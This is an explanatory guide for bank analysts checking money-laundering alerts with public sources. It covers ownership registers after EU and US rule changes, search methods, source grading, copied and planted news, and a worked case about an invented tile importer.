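The EU told member states to set up ownership registers in 2015 and opened them to the general public in 2018. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access, in two cases from Luxembourg. It found that letting a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances intruded too much on privacy. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that at least eight countries closed their registers to the public immediately. Fourteen formally kept them open, though often with fees, identity checks or a limit of one download at a time. Transparency International campaigns for open registers and strongly criticised the ruling.

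A 2024 directive replaced public access with access for people who have a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, these include journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on the subject, and anyone likely to do business with the company concerned. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. In September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 of the 27 because they had not declared that they had done so.

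Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what those countries had done by late November. Austria had new rules in force. Greece had passed a law but had not started granting access under it, and Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. Bulgaria had closed a consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in the other eleven, including Cyprus. Some countries on the list, such as France and Luxembourg, do grant some form of access.

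Access therefore varies widely between countries. Czechia closed its public register completely in December 2025, according to Kyckr, a company that sells register data. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that anyone could still search Estonia's register by a person's name in November 2026. Since 10 November, the directive (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) has required registers to answer legitimate-interest requests within 12 working days, which is slow for an analyst with a queue of alerts, and it allows more time if requests suddenly surge.

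Banks inside the EU don't need this route because the directive gives them "timely access" when they carry out due diligence on a customer, although a country may charge them a fee. The 2022 ruling therefore hurt journalists far more than banks, but it also affects banks indirectly because analysts rely on what journalists publish. The OpenLux investigation, for example, used Luxembourg's public register to trace foreign wealth linked to corruption and organised crime.

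A bank outside the EU has more limited access. It must show that it needs the information for due diligence on a customer or prospective customer, which doesn't obviously cover a customer's supplier. If it does, it can see the owner's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth, and the size of the stake. A matching month and year of birth is about twelve times as informative as a matching year alone. But the bank has no right to see past owners or the wider ownership structure, which the directive reserves for journalists, campaign groups and foreign authorities. The register logs the search and must not alert the company, but an owner who files a data-protection request can find out which bank searched.

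In 2025 Kyckr found that only 12 of the 27 EU registers were in practice open to journalists, researchers and regulated firms from outside the EU.

Lists of ordinary shareholders may also become harder to see. In Latvia, anyone could download the personal details of every shareholder in a public limited company, including their address and identity number. In September 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data-protection law forbids such unconditional online disclosure (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, 2026). Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, reads the decision as a continuation of the 2022 ruling.

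The United States never had a public ownership register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their owners to a FinCEN database for law enforcement, and banks could consult it only with the customer's consent. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted US companies and US owners. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), in force since 14 August, made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies that register to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners. FinCEN will delete what US persons have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

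Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), 99.9 percent of businesses are exempt and the data will be gone by February 2027. It is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting it, according to *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, a note on the case by the law firm Sidley. For now, an analyst has no official register to check for the owners of a Delaware company, because Delaware's own register doesn't list them either. The analyst often has only what the owner tells the bank.

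### Courts, regulators and newspapers

Court records are the natural place to check a conviction. US federal courts put most of their files online for a small fee per page, but each state runs its own system. Many European countries remove names from the judgments they publish. In Cyprus, the free database CyLaw has Supreme Court judgments and a selection from the lower courts, so an appeal in the furniture case would be easier to find than the original trial, and a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that there was no conviction.

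Analysts can use insolvency registers to check a customer's explanation for a transaction. If a customer says a large deposit is savings from a successful business, a bankruptcy last year would cast doubt on that. Registers may keep these records only briefly. Britain's register of individual insolvencies, for example, removes a bankruptcy three months after it ends. Official gazettes keep the original notices for longer.

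Financial regulators publish registers of licensed firms and warnings about unlicensed ones. A warning usually appears only after people have complained, and by then the fraudsters may be using another name. Some fraudsters copy a genuine firm's name and licence number, so the analyst should also compare the web address and telephone number with the regulator's entry.

News archives cover much that never reaches a court or regulator, including allegations and investigations, but their follow-up is unreliable. A newspaper that reports an arrest on its front page may never report the acquittal. In the EU, people can ask a search engine to remove results from searches for their name. The article normally stays on the newspaper's own site, and the analyst can often still find it by searching for the company, the town or the crime.

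### Websites, buildings, ships and blockchains

If official records and the news don't settle the matter, the analyst can check whether the business matches the customer's description, starting with its website. The text is advertising, but the registration date of the web address is harder to fake, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of many sites. If a furniture maker "established in 1998" registered its web address in February and the archive has no earlier copies of its site, the analyst should ask for other evidence of the business's history. There may be an innocent reason, such as a change of name.

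Maps and street images can show whether a supplier's address is a warehouse or a flat above a bakery. The images normally have a date, and outside large cities they can be many years old.

Analysts can use trade data to check whether goods actually moved. US customs releases details from the cargo lists of arriving ships, which commercial firms collect and resell. Companies can ask to have their names withheld, and the lists don't cover goods that come by lorry or plane. European countries generally publish no comparable records of individual shipments. If the importer has a shipping document that names a vessel, the analyst can look up the vessel's movements on a ship-tracking site. The positions come from a transmitter on board, which the crew can switch off or feed with false data, and even a genuine port call doesn't show what was in the container.

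Social media is best for finding relationships. A wedding photograph may show that the importer and the supplier's director are brothers-in-law, which the company register would not. A social media account is poor evidence of identity, since anyone can open one in any name.

Analysts can use public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, to check a customer's claim that a deposit came from selling bitcoin. They can ask the customer for the transaction number and check the amount and time within minutes. The ledger lists addresses, which are strings of letters and digits, instead of names. Specialist firms try to work out who is behind them. For example, when one payment draws on several addresses, these firms usually assume that one person controls them all, which is sometimes wrong. Trades inside a cryptocurrency exchange don't appear on the ledger.

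### How to build a search

Suppose the supplier's director appears in the alert as Giorgos Hadjigeorgiou. His passport may spell the name Georgios Chatzigeorgiou, and a Cypriot newspaper would print Γιώργος Χατζηγεωργίου. The analyst should search for each version in quotation marks to find the exact phrase. This will still miss some articles, because Greek names change with the grammar. In a report on the trial "of Giorgos", his first name becomes Γιώργου. Searching for the surname alone avoids this problem but finds far too many people, so the analyst adds words for the crime.

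Those words need to be in the local language too. Greek reporters write απάτη for fraud and ξέπλυμα χρήματος, literally "money washing", for laundering. A court would use the legal term νομιμοποίηση εσόδων, roughly "legalisation of proceeds". One possible search is:

Χατζηγεωργίου (απάτη OR "ξέπλυμα χρήματος" OR "νομιμοποίηση εσόδων")

The Wolfsberg Group recommends searching with precise words for the offence, such as "bribe" or "theft", over words for a stage in the proceedings, such as "arrested" or "alleged", which bring in many irrelevant results. That is good advice for a bank that screens thousands of customers. An analyst checking one reported conviction also needs the stage words, including those for acquittal (αθώωση) and appeal (έφεση), because a search that uses only incriminating words tends to find the accusation and miss how the case ended.

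The alert gives the year 2019, so the analyst might start with 2018 to 2020 to catch both the charge and the trial, then remove the date limit to look for an appeal. Search engines often estimate a page's date, so a date limit can exclude the right article. If a search for the name finds nothing, a search for the age, the town and the offence may help, because Greek-language crime reports often identify a suspect only as "a 47-year-old".

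Analysts next search for details connected to the subject, such as fellow directors, former company names, telephone numbers and addresses. Searching a register by person can reveal that two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner. Foreign registers can also help. In 2018 Czech campaigners from Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Connections become weaker, however, as the search moves further from the subject.

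An analyst can always run one more search, so it helps to decide beforehand when to stop. The analyst can reasonably stop when an official record settles the claim, when new searches keep returning the same articles, or when the remaining doubt no longer affects the decision. If the time for a first-level review runs out while an important claim is still unresolved, the alert should go to the next level.

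How much an empty search proves depends on what the sources would have shown. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the director has a fraud conviction, and that the sources searched would reveal 60 percent of such convictions. If nothing turns up, the chance falls to

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.15

or 15 percent. If the sources would reveal only 10 percent of convictions, the same empty result lowers the chance from 30 to just 28 percent. An English-language search about a provincial Cypriot trial is probably closer to the second case.

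### Open web or paid database

Search engines are free, and they reach material that no database collects, such as a village newspaper or a supplier's holiday photographs. The Wolfsberg Group warns that they were not designed to assess financial crime. They rank pages by factors that users can't see, including each user's own browsing, so two analysts can get different results from the same search. A relevant article may appear many pages into the results. Publishers also change and delete pages, so a later search may miss something an earlier one found.

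Paid databases keep many articles that are no longer on the open web. Vendors tag them by offence and by stage of proceedings, and the bank can filter them by date of birth, which saves a lot of time when a retail customer has a common name. The main weakness is coverage, because the vendor chooses which newspapers to include and may include very few in Greek or Georgian. A bank can test this by taking twenty convictions that it knows the Cypriot press reported and counting how many are in the database.

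A database profile is also somebody else's summary and may have combined information about two people, so the analyst should open the original article. Paying for a database doesn't remove the limits on access to a closed ownership register. The directive allows vendors to obtain EU ownership data only for products that they supply to regulated institutions and authorities, and they must show that a contract with one of these requires the data.

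For most alerts, it makes sense to start with the paid database and use the open web for what the database is likely to miss, especially local news and the subject's own pages.

### What the analyst may collect and how to behave

A bank isn't always allowed to store what it finds on a public page. European data-protection law already restricts records of criminal offences to uses that EU or national law authorises. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* describes the more specific safeguards that a new anti-money-laundering regulation adds from 10 July 2027. Article 76 of the regulation lets banks process data on convictions and offences only where this is strictly necessary to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing.

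The same article (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires banks to have procedures that distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. If a newspaper reported that police questioned a man in 2018, the bank should not record him as a fraudster in 2027. Banks may use the data only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, so they can't share it with the mortgage department.

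The regulation also covers especially sensitive data, such as health, religion and political opinions. According to a copy of the text from the legal publisher Better Regulation, the data must come from reliable sources and be accurate and up to date, and the bank must have told customers that it may process such data. A search on a name can easily turn up a political party membership or an appeal for cancer treatment. The analyst should leave such information out of the record unless it bears on the payments.

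Analysts should not contact the subject, or the subject's friends or employer, to check a story. The law forbids tipping off a customer about a report, and it is easy to do so by accident. LinkedIn can show its members who has viewed their profiles, and the owner of a small website may notice a visitor from a bank's network, particularly if the site gets little traffic. Many investigators therefore use a separate browser that doesn't reveal where they work. This also keeps malicious software on a dubious site away from the bank's systems, as long as nobody downloads files from the browser onto an ordinary office computer.

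Hiding the bank's network address is different from using a false account to pretend to be someone else, which breaks the rules of the large social networks and may break the law in some places. Information that a person shows only to accepted friends is not open-source, so an analyst should not send a friend request, even from a real account.

Finally, the analyst should save each page that matters, because it may change. A good copy includes the whole page, its web address, the date and time, and the search terms that led to it. If the page is in another language, the file needs the original text as well as the translation. The analyst should keep the copy on the bank's own systems, because a public archiving site may show everyone which page was saved. Some investigators also record a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will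 no longer match the recorded one.

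## Judging how much a source proves

On its own, a saved web page proves only that somebody published it. How well it supports an allegation of fraud against the Cypriot supplier's director depends on who wrote it and how they knew. The analyst can judge this by asking whether the source is reliable, whether the report is first-hand, whether it is independent of the other reports and the alert, and whether it is relevant to the activity that the software flagged.

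### The questions applied to one article

Suppose the search in the invented furniture case turns up a June 2019 article in a Limassol newspaper. According to the article, a local court convicted Giorgos Hadjigeorgiou of fraud. His age and company leave no real doubt that he is the supplier's director.

Reliability depends on the subject as well as the publisher. A local paper with a court reporter is a good source for verdicts but may be a poor one for offshore companies. The Wolfsberg Group lists general signs of a reliable publisher, including editorial oversight, political neutrality, and articles that give names, dates and figures, with their sources. It rates international agencies and national newspapers highly, and suggests that banks may discount blogs and tabloids. But only the local paper may cover a provincial fraud trial, and a tabloid reporter who attended the hearing knows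 more about it than a national reporter who wasn't there.

A Limassol reporter covering a conviction may have been in court, read the judgment, or heard about it from a lawyer. If the article names the judge and gives the length of the sentence, the reporter was probably in court or read the judgment. An article that says only "sources say" could be relying on anyone. A rumour is still unconfirmed when a careful newspaper repeats it.

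Relevance is often the quickest thing to check, and there is no point in tracing the origin of a story that wouldn't matter if it were true. If Hadjigeorgiou was convicted of issuing false invoices, the conviction is closely related to the flagged activity, because false invoices are commonly used to disguise transfers abroad as trade payments. If he was convicted of claiming disability benefit while working, that casts some doubt on his honesty but has little bearing on a €48,000 furniture order. Neither conviction would prove that the March payment was laundering.

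A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. A first-hand account doesn't help if the crime it describes is irrelevant, and an anonymous blog doesn't become a better source when a good newspaper quotes it. Independence is usually the hardest to establish, because it is seldom obvious that one article was copied from another.

### Grades borrowed from intelligence work

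Intelligence services have separated the source from the information since the 1940s. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO also uses, an officer gives the source a letter and the information a number. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the grades:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
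| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but nothing else on the subject |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, so that a good source with an unlikely story might get A5. In practice they rarely do. Icard cites a 1968 study of 695 ratings from US Army field exercises, in which 87 percent paired a letter with the matching number, such as A1 or C3. Three quarters of the ratings were B2, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Some clustering is natural, because good sources tend to supply good information. But if nearly every report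 is rated B2, the grade hardly helps the reader tell one from another.

Readers also have trouble using the grades consistently. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate graded information, and collected most of the ratings twice. People's repeated ratings were least consistent when the two grades conflicted sharply, or when both were high or both low. They were most consistent when the grades differed moderately.

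The number is also less useful for checking news reports because it mostly measures whether a claim fits what the officer already knows. A newspaper's accurate scoop would get a 4 because nobody else has reported it yet, and a false story could get a 2 if it agrees with earlier false stories.

British police use a simpler system, which the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* explains. The officer rates the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, then records how the source came to know the information. The main options are that the source knew it directly, heard it from someone else, or heard it from someone else but with corroboration. The corroboration must be first-hand and come from a different original source. HMRC, the tax authority, describes an older British system in a page of its manual, *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*. That system had five grades for sources,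 starting with "always reliable", although no one can know that a source is always reliable.

The police grades suit bank work better because they cover two of the four questions, whether a report is first-hand and whether it is independent. But an analyst doesn't need a code. A note such as "Limassol paper, reporter apparently in court, no second report found" takes a few seconds longer to write than "B2" and is far more useful to a colleague.

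### Allegations, charges and verdicts

The Wolfsberg Group divides a criminal case into stages, from allegation through investigation and charges to conviction. A bank can set its screening software to start raising alerts at any of these stages. Starting at allegation produces more alerts, but the group thinks they may be less useful.

How much an allegation proves depends on how much the person making it knows. An investigation shows that an authority thought the matter worth examining, but many investigations are dropped without publicity. A charge normally means that a prosecutor believed the evidence could persuade a court. A conviction is much stronger evidence, because a court has heard both sides and applied the strict criminal standard of proof, but the analyst still needs to check for an appeal.

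The lack of a conviction may not be enough to dismiss an allegation, according to European Banking Authority guidelines that Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, adopted in 2021. Firms should judge an allegation's credibility by the quality and independence of the source and the persistence of the reporting, among other things. From July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require banks to separate allegations from convictions and to take account of the presumption of innocence when they do. It also limits the criminal data they may process to money laundering, the crimes that generate the money, and terrorist financing, so a conviction for drunk driving doesn't belong in the file. These rules are compatible because a bank can find an allegation credible enough to investigate further without recording the customer as guilty.

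The Wolfsberg Group's stages don't include acquittal, although plenty of cases end that way. An acquittal usually means that the prosecution failed to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A bank must report suspicions based on much weaker evidence, so an acquittal doesn't automatically end its inquiry. But the analyst can no longer rely on the original arrest report and should look for the court's reasons. If the court found that another director had signed the false invoices, little evidence remains against Hadjigeorgiou. If a witness refused to testify, the bank transfers the prosecution presented may still be relevant. The analyst should also look for the reason when a prosecutor drops charges, because the suspect may have been innocent or the time limit may have passed. A company that settles without admitting fault may have done what the authorities alleged, or may have wanted to avoid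 years of legal costs.

A story's age also affects how much it proves. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks limit how many years back they search, perhaps with different limits for different crimes, but it doesn't recommend a number. A 2009 conviction for issuing false invoices still matters if the same man's invoices look wrong today, but much less if he has sold the company. An arrest in 2012 with no later news is weak evidence, because a trial would normally have left some trace by now, although local papers often don't report the outcome. The analyst should also check when the events took place, because an article from last month may retell a story from 2011.

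World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, had an out-of-date profile of the Finsbury Park Mosque in London. The profile relied on press reports and allegations from many years earlier, before the mosque was reorganised and the company that now ran it was founded, according to the media-law blog Inforrm (2017). The mosque's bank closed its account and several other banks turned it away. The mosque attributed this to the profile, which it knew nothing about until the BBC told it in June 2015. It sued for libel and accepted the publisher's offer to make amends.

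### Ten articles that are really one

A profile like the mosque's can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose the alert on the Cypriot supplier came from a commercial database whose entry relied on the Limassol article. The analyst searches the web and finds ten sites that report the conviction, all of which copied that article. The ten reports look like strong support but provide only circular confirmation, because they repeat the source of the alert and add no new evidence.

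Counting copies of an article as independent evidence can cause a large error, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks an allegation has a 5 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that an article like this is four times as likely to appear if the allegation is true as if it is false. One article raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. A second, independent article raises them to 16 to 19, or about 46 percent. An analyst who treats ten copies of the first article as independent multiplies the odds by four ten times and gets about 55,000 to 1, but the correct probability is still 17 percent. If the analyst based the initial estimate on an alert that came from the article, finding the article shouldn't raise the estimate at all.

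Copied reports are hard to ignore, even for people who know they are copies. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, and the experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) suggest that it also makes the source seem more credible. The European guidelines could encourage analysts to give copies too much weight, since they treat persistent reporting as a sign of credibility. Persistent reporting is a good sign if reporters keep finding new facts, but not if websites are just copying an old one.

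Sources that appear independent may also be connected. Raw Story's *Islamophobic bloggers are getting their political enemies added* describes a World-Check profile that cited two websites. The named author of an article on one site was also listed as the director of the other, and neither site attributed its allegations to a news outlet or a government agency. According to The Intercept's *Flimsy evidence and fringe sources land people on secretive banking watch list* (2017), Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, said 49 of the world's 50 largest banks used it. If two banks close a customer's accounts, they may both be reacting to the same database entry, so a third bank shouldn't treat the closures as further evidence.

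A lawyer wrote on Inforrm (2017) that World-Check included newspaper reports with few checks, if any, and seemed to have no process for updating entries when the original report proved wrong. The company may have changed its methods since, but the criticism is another reason to open the articles a profile cites.

### How to trace copies to their origin

The analyst can start by listing the reports with their dates, authors and stated sources. Links, news-agency initials and phrases such as "according to" followed by a newspaper's name often lead to an earlier version. If the reports have none of these, the analyst can put an unusual sentence from one of them in quotation marks and search for it. For a translated story, guessing the original wording and searching in that language works better.

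Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying. Two reporters who attended the trial would probably agree on the sentence, but would be unlikely to misspell the judge's name in the same way or make the same error in converting euros to dollars. A reverse image search can also help by finding earlier uses of the same photograph.

A website can change the date on a page, so the oldest date is not always the true one. The first copy in the Internet Archive shows that a page existed by the day it was archived, though the page may be much older. When an analyst can trace a claim no further back than one article, they still have to ask how its writer knew. If three newspapers write their own stories from the same police press release, they are independent evidence that the police issued it, but they count as one source on whether the suspect committed the crime.

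Software that rewrites articles makes it harder to trace them to their source. If no two copies share a sentence, searching for exact wording will fail, and the analyst has to compare the facts instead. If eleven reports all give the same four details and no others, they probably have a common origin.

The best way to confirm the conviction is to find a source that doesn't depend on the article, such as the judgment, an appeal, or a notice in an official gazette. In the furniture case, a court document with the case number would be stronger evidence than any number of further news sites. If no such document is available, the analyst has one newspaper report of a conviction. That may well be enough to escalate the alert, as long as the analyst describes it as one source rather than eleven.

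### When the search finds nothing

An empty search can also mislead. As an earlier example showed, it may be weak evidence that a particular conviction doesn't exist. It is often even weaker evidence that someone isn't laundering money, because most launderers have probably never appeared in a newspaper.

Imagine 10,000 customers with similar alerts, of whom 5 percent, or 500, are launderers. Suppose a search comes back clean for 70 percent of the launderers and 95 percent of the innocent customers. All these figures are invented. Clean searches then include 350 launderers and 9,025 innocent customers, so the chance that a customer with a clean search is a launderer is

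350 / (350 + 9,025) = 0.037

or about 3.7 percent. The search has lowered the suspicion from 5 percent, but not by much. A search that does find something is far more informative. It would pick out 150 launderers and 475 innocent customers, which raises the chance to 24 percent, although most of the people it picks out are still innocent.

The search would have to expose about 82 percent of launderers, instead of 30 percent, to bring the suspicion down to 1 percent. Repeating it in another database that covers the same newspapers wouldn't help. An equally good, independent second search would lower the suspicion from 3.7 to 2.8 percent.

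Evidence for the innocent explanation usually lowers the probability of laundering more than an absence of bad news does. Suppose 60 percent of innocent importers can produce a genuine customs declaration for the goods, but only 10 percent of launderers can. Seeing one would cut the remaining 3.7 percent probability to about 0.6 percent. An analyst who wants to close an alert should therefore look for signs that the business is real as well as checking for bad news.

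### Planted, bought and missing information

People also distort public information deliberately, by publishing false claims to damage a rival, paying for favourable coverage, and getting accurate articles removed.

Hazim Nada, an American Egyptian oil trader, lost access to several personal and company accounts after World-Check listed him as a terrorist. The listing relied on news articles that the Emirati government had allegedly planted. World-Check deleted the entry after nine days and apologised, but by then he had lost his business. An analyst who had only counted the articles would have found plenty of support for the listing. An analyst learns more by asking who would benefit from the story, whether it cites any document a reader could check, and whether it first appeared on an obscure site during a lawsuit or business dispute.

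Some false stories use the name of a real newspaper. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues note in *Credibility as a double-edged sword* (2026) that disinformation often features reputable sources to make it more believable. An analyst who sees a screenshot of an article, or a link with a slightly odd web address, should find the article on the newspaper's own site before relying on it.

Governments can also use criminal charges against opponents. In March 2025 Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival, in a corruption investigation. He denied the accusations, and his party called the case political. If a bank's customer were a contractor in the same investigation, newspapers could report the accusation accurately without establishing whether it was true. The Wolfsberg Group suggests consulting the Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign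 group Reporters Without Borders, to judge how independent a country's press is, but this doesn't help the analyst judge the courts. Dismissing the charges automatically would be as wrong as accepting them automatically, because a government's opponents can be corrupt too. The analyst can instead look for evidence that doesn't come from the prosecutors, such as the public contracts and the customer's own payments.

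Favourable coverage needs the same scrutiny. Companies can buy articles, awards and interviews, and some websites label these as advertising only in small print. Several flattering profiles of a businessman in one month, with the same photograph and no critical questions, are evidence that a publicist arranged them. Such profiles can also push a critical article onto later pages of search results, which few people read.

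Sometimes a critical article disappears from search results while it is still online. In 2025 the American journalist Jack Poulson discovered that Google's results no longer included articles he had written about a technology executive. Somebody had misused a Google tool for reporting outdated pages, changing capital letters in the web addresses so that Google treated live pages as missing. Google has since fixed the fault. An analyst can guard against this kind of manipulation by using a second search engine and directly searching the sites of newspapers most likely to have covered the subject.

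Information can also disappear lawfully. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026) concerns a Swedish company that sells online access to criminal judgments. A person convicted in 2011 asked the company to erase the record. The company did so only later, under its own storage policy, and the person sued for damages. The court held in July 2026 that selling such access is not, in principle, journalism, so the people convicted can use the full remedies of data-protection law. More of them may now ask for erasure. A clean result from such a database could mean that the person was never convicted or that the company has deleted the record.

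A shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no real business, can have a convincing website within an hour. AI tools now let anyone produce clean text and neat pages, so checking a site's claims is better than relying on the spelling mistakes and poor layout that the Wolfsberg Group treats as signs of an unreliable site. Searching for a sentence from the "About us" page may reveal the same history under other company names, and a reverse image search may show that the sales director's picture is a stock photo. An analyst can also ring a customer or trade association named on the site, using a number found elsewhere, provided this doesn't reveal the bank's interest in the company.

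AI-written text has also reached well-known publications. In August 2025, Wired and Business Insider took down articles by a freelance writer named Margaux Blanchard. Somebody had apparently invented her and used AI to write the articles. Both publications have professional editors, so they would have passed most tests of a reliable source. When an important claim depends on a single article, the analyst should use another source to confirm that at least one person, company or document in it exists.

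## Deciding, writing the record and reporting

After confirming whom an alert concerns and weighing the public sources, the analyst can close the alert, keep watching the account, or escalate the alert to a fuller investigation that may end in a report. Some questions nearly always remain unanswered, so the analyst has to judge how much doubt is acceptable for each outcome.

### What each outcome needs

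To close an alert, the analyst needs a legitimate explanation for the flagged activity and at least one piece of evidence that could have contradicted the explanation but didn't. A genuine customs declaration can serve as this evidence, but a news search that finds nothing negative usually can't.

Keeping watch makes sense when the explanation fits so far but depends on something that hasn't happened yet. If a firm paid a supplier in advance for goods due in November, the analyst can make a note to check in December whether they arrived. The note needs a date and a result that would reopen the matter, because otherwise watching becomes a way to avoid deciding. Once the bank has reason to suspect the customer, watching can't replace a report, because the law then sets a deadline for filing one.

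Escalating an alert takes less evidence than filing a report. A first-level analyst should escalate an alert if the evidence contradicts the customer's explanation, or if an important claim is still unresolved when the time for the review runs out. The investigator who takes over then applies the legal test for reporting. Reporting a customer is a separate decision from closing the account, and the US reporting rule doesn't require closure.

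### An importer that kept almost nothing

The people, companies and figures in this case are invented. Tarn Street Tile, a small New Jersey company, has imported ceramic tiles for four years and sells them to local shops. Over the past year it took in $610,000 and paid its suppliers $430,000, so it kept about 30 percent for other costs and profit.

On 14 September 2026 the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. Between 1 and 9 September, Tarn Street received five payments totalling $412,000 from Brightwater Interiors, a Florida company. Tarn Street sent $405,000 of this to Calder Vale Ceramics, a British company. It had never dealt with either company before. The alert's stated reason is that more than 90 percent of the incoming money left within 48 hours. Investigators call this pass-through activity, and launderers use it to put another company between the money and its source.

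When the bank asks about the payments, Tarn Street's owner replies that Brightwater is refitting a hotel in Tampa and needed tiles quickly. This would explain the speed, since a small firm can't pay a supplier $405,000 until its own customer has paid. If the owner's account is true, there should be an invoice, a shipping document and a supplier that trades in tiles.

The owner sends an invoice from Calder Vale for $405,000 of porcelain tiles. The first-level analyst finds a June article in a Tampa newspaper about the hotel's plan to renovate 180 rooms. Searches of sanctions lists and news archives turn up nothing on the three companies. The analyst drafts a closure note: "Large order for hotel project, confirmed by press. Invoice on file. No adverse media. In line with business."

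The draft tests very little, though it looks thorough. The article confirms the renovation but doesn't mention Brightwater or Tarn Street. The invoice comes from the company that received the money, which could have written one whether or not the tiles existed. The draft also leaves out a warning sign in the bank's own records. Tarn Street usually keeps 30 percent of what it takes in, but this time it kept $7,000, or 1.7 percent.

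A colleague notices the missing profit and sends the alert to an investigator, who searches further on 21 September.

| Source | Finding | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Florida company register | Brightwater dates from 2024. Its manager is Owen Tresk, at a private house in Tampa | Little on its own |
| British company register | Calder Vale dates from 20 July 2026. Its only director and owner is Owen Tresk, at the same house | Contradicts the account of an ordinary supplier |
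| US cargo records | 31 earlier tile shipments to Tarn Street from Spain and Portugal, none from Calder Vale | Tarn Street is a real importer, but the new order may not have arrived yet |
| Tampa building permits | The hotel's permit names another contractor | Weakens the hotel story slightly, since Brightwater could be a subcontractor |
| News and court databases | Nothing on Tresk | Almost nothing |

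The entry in the British register changes the decision. Tresk's Florida company paid Tarn Street, which sent 98 percent of the money on to Tresk's British company. The name is unusual and the address is a house, not the office of an agent who registers hundreds of firms, so the two entries very probably refer to the same man.

Suppose the investigator had put the chance of laundering at 10 percent before this search. Suppose one person controls both ends in 1 of 100 honest orders like this and in 30 of 100 pass-through schemes. The finding then multiplies the odds of laundering by 30, from 1:9 to 30:9, which is a probability of 77 percent. The inputs are guesses, but even if the finding multiplied the odds by only 10, the probability would be about 53 percent.

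An honest explanation is still possible. Tresk may have set up a British company to buy tiles and paid Tarn Street a small fee to handle the import paperwork, which would account for the $7,000. The bank asks for the bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the goods. The owner answers that the tiles haven't left yet and nobody has booked a ship. This doesn't fit the hurry that was the reason for the quick payment. The bank now knows of no reasonable explanation, and on 2 October it files a report, although it can't name the crime behind the money or be sure there was one.

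If the British register had shown a tile wholesaler founded in 2009 with an unrelated owner, a matching bill of lading would have justified closing the alert. If it had shown the same wholesaler but the goods had not yet shipped, the bank could have kept watching until the delivery date.

### The written record

A good record allows a stranger to repeat the work and disagree with the result. It sets out the claims that the analyst tested, the searches, the sources with their dates, any evidence against the conclusion, and the reason for the outcome. The record for Tarn Street might read:

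> The alert of 14 September 2026 concerned Tarn Street Tile, which received $412,000 from Brightwater Interiors on 1–9 September and sent $405,000 to Calder Vale Ceramics within 48 hours of receipt. I confirmed that Tarn Street is a genuine importer, could not confirm that the payments are for hotel tiles, and found evidence contradicting the claim that Calder Vale is an independent supplier. On 21 September I searched the Florida and British company registers for both company names and "Owen Tresk", cargo records for all three companies since January 2022, Tampa building permits by hotel address, and news and court databases for "Owen Tresk" and all company names with no date limit. I saved copies in the case file. Tresk manages Brightwater and owns Calder Vale, which was formed on 20 July 2026. Both registers list the same name and home address, though the Florida entry has no birth date.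 Tarn Street kept 1.7 percent of the money, against about 30 percent over the past year. Some evidence supports an honest explanation. Tarn Street has four years of normal trade and 31 earlier shipments, a newspaper article of 9 June 2026 confirms the hotel renovation but names none of the companies, and I found no adverse media on anyone involved. Tresk may be paying Tarn Street to handle imports. I could not establish whether the tiles exist, where Brightwater's money came from, or whether Tarn Street's owner knows that Tresk owns Calder Vale. On 2 October I decided to report because the funds returned to the control of the person who sent them, through a company with no clear role, and because Tarn Street's owner could supply no shipping document on 28 September.

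In the record, the analyst doesn't call Tresk a launderer and notes the missing birth date, which is the weakest point in the identification. A reviewer who disagrees with the decision can see which fact to challenge.

### Deadlines and decisions not to report

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may be grounds for one, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, as of August 2026. If the bank has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of first detecting the facts. If the matter needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once.

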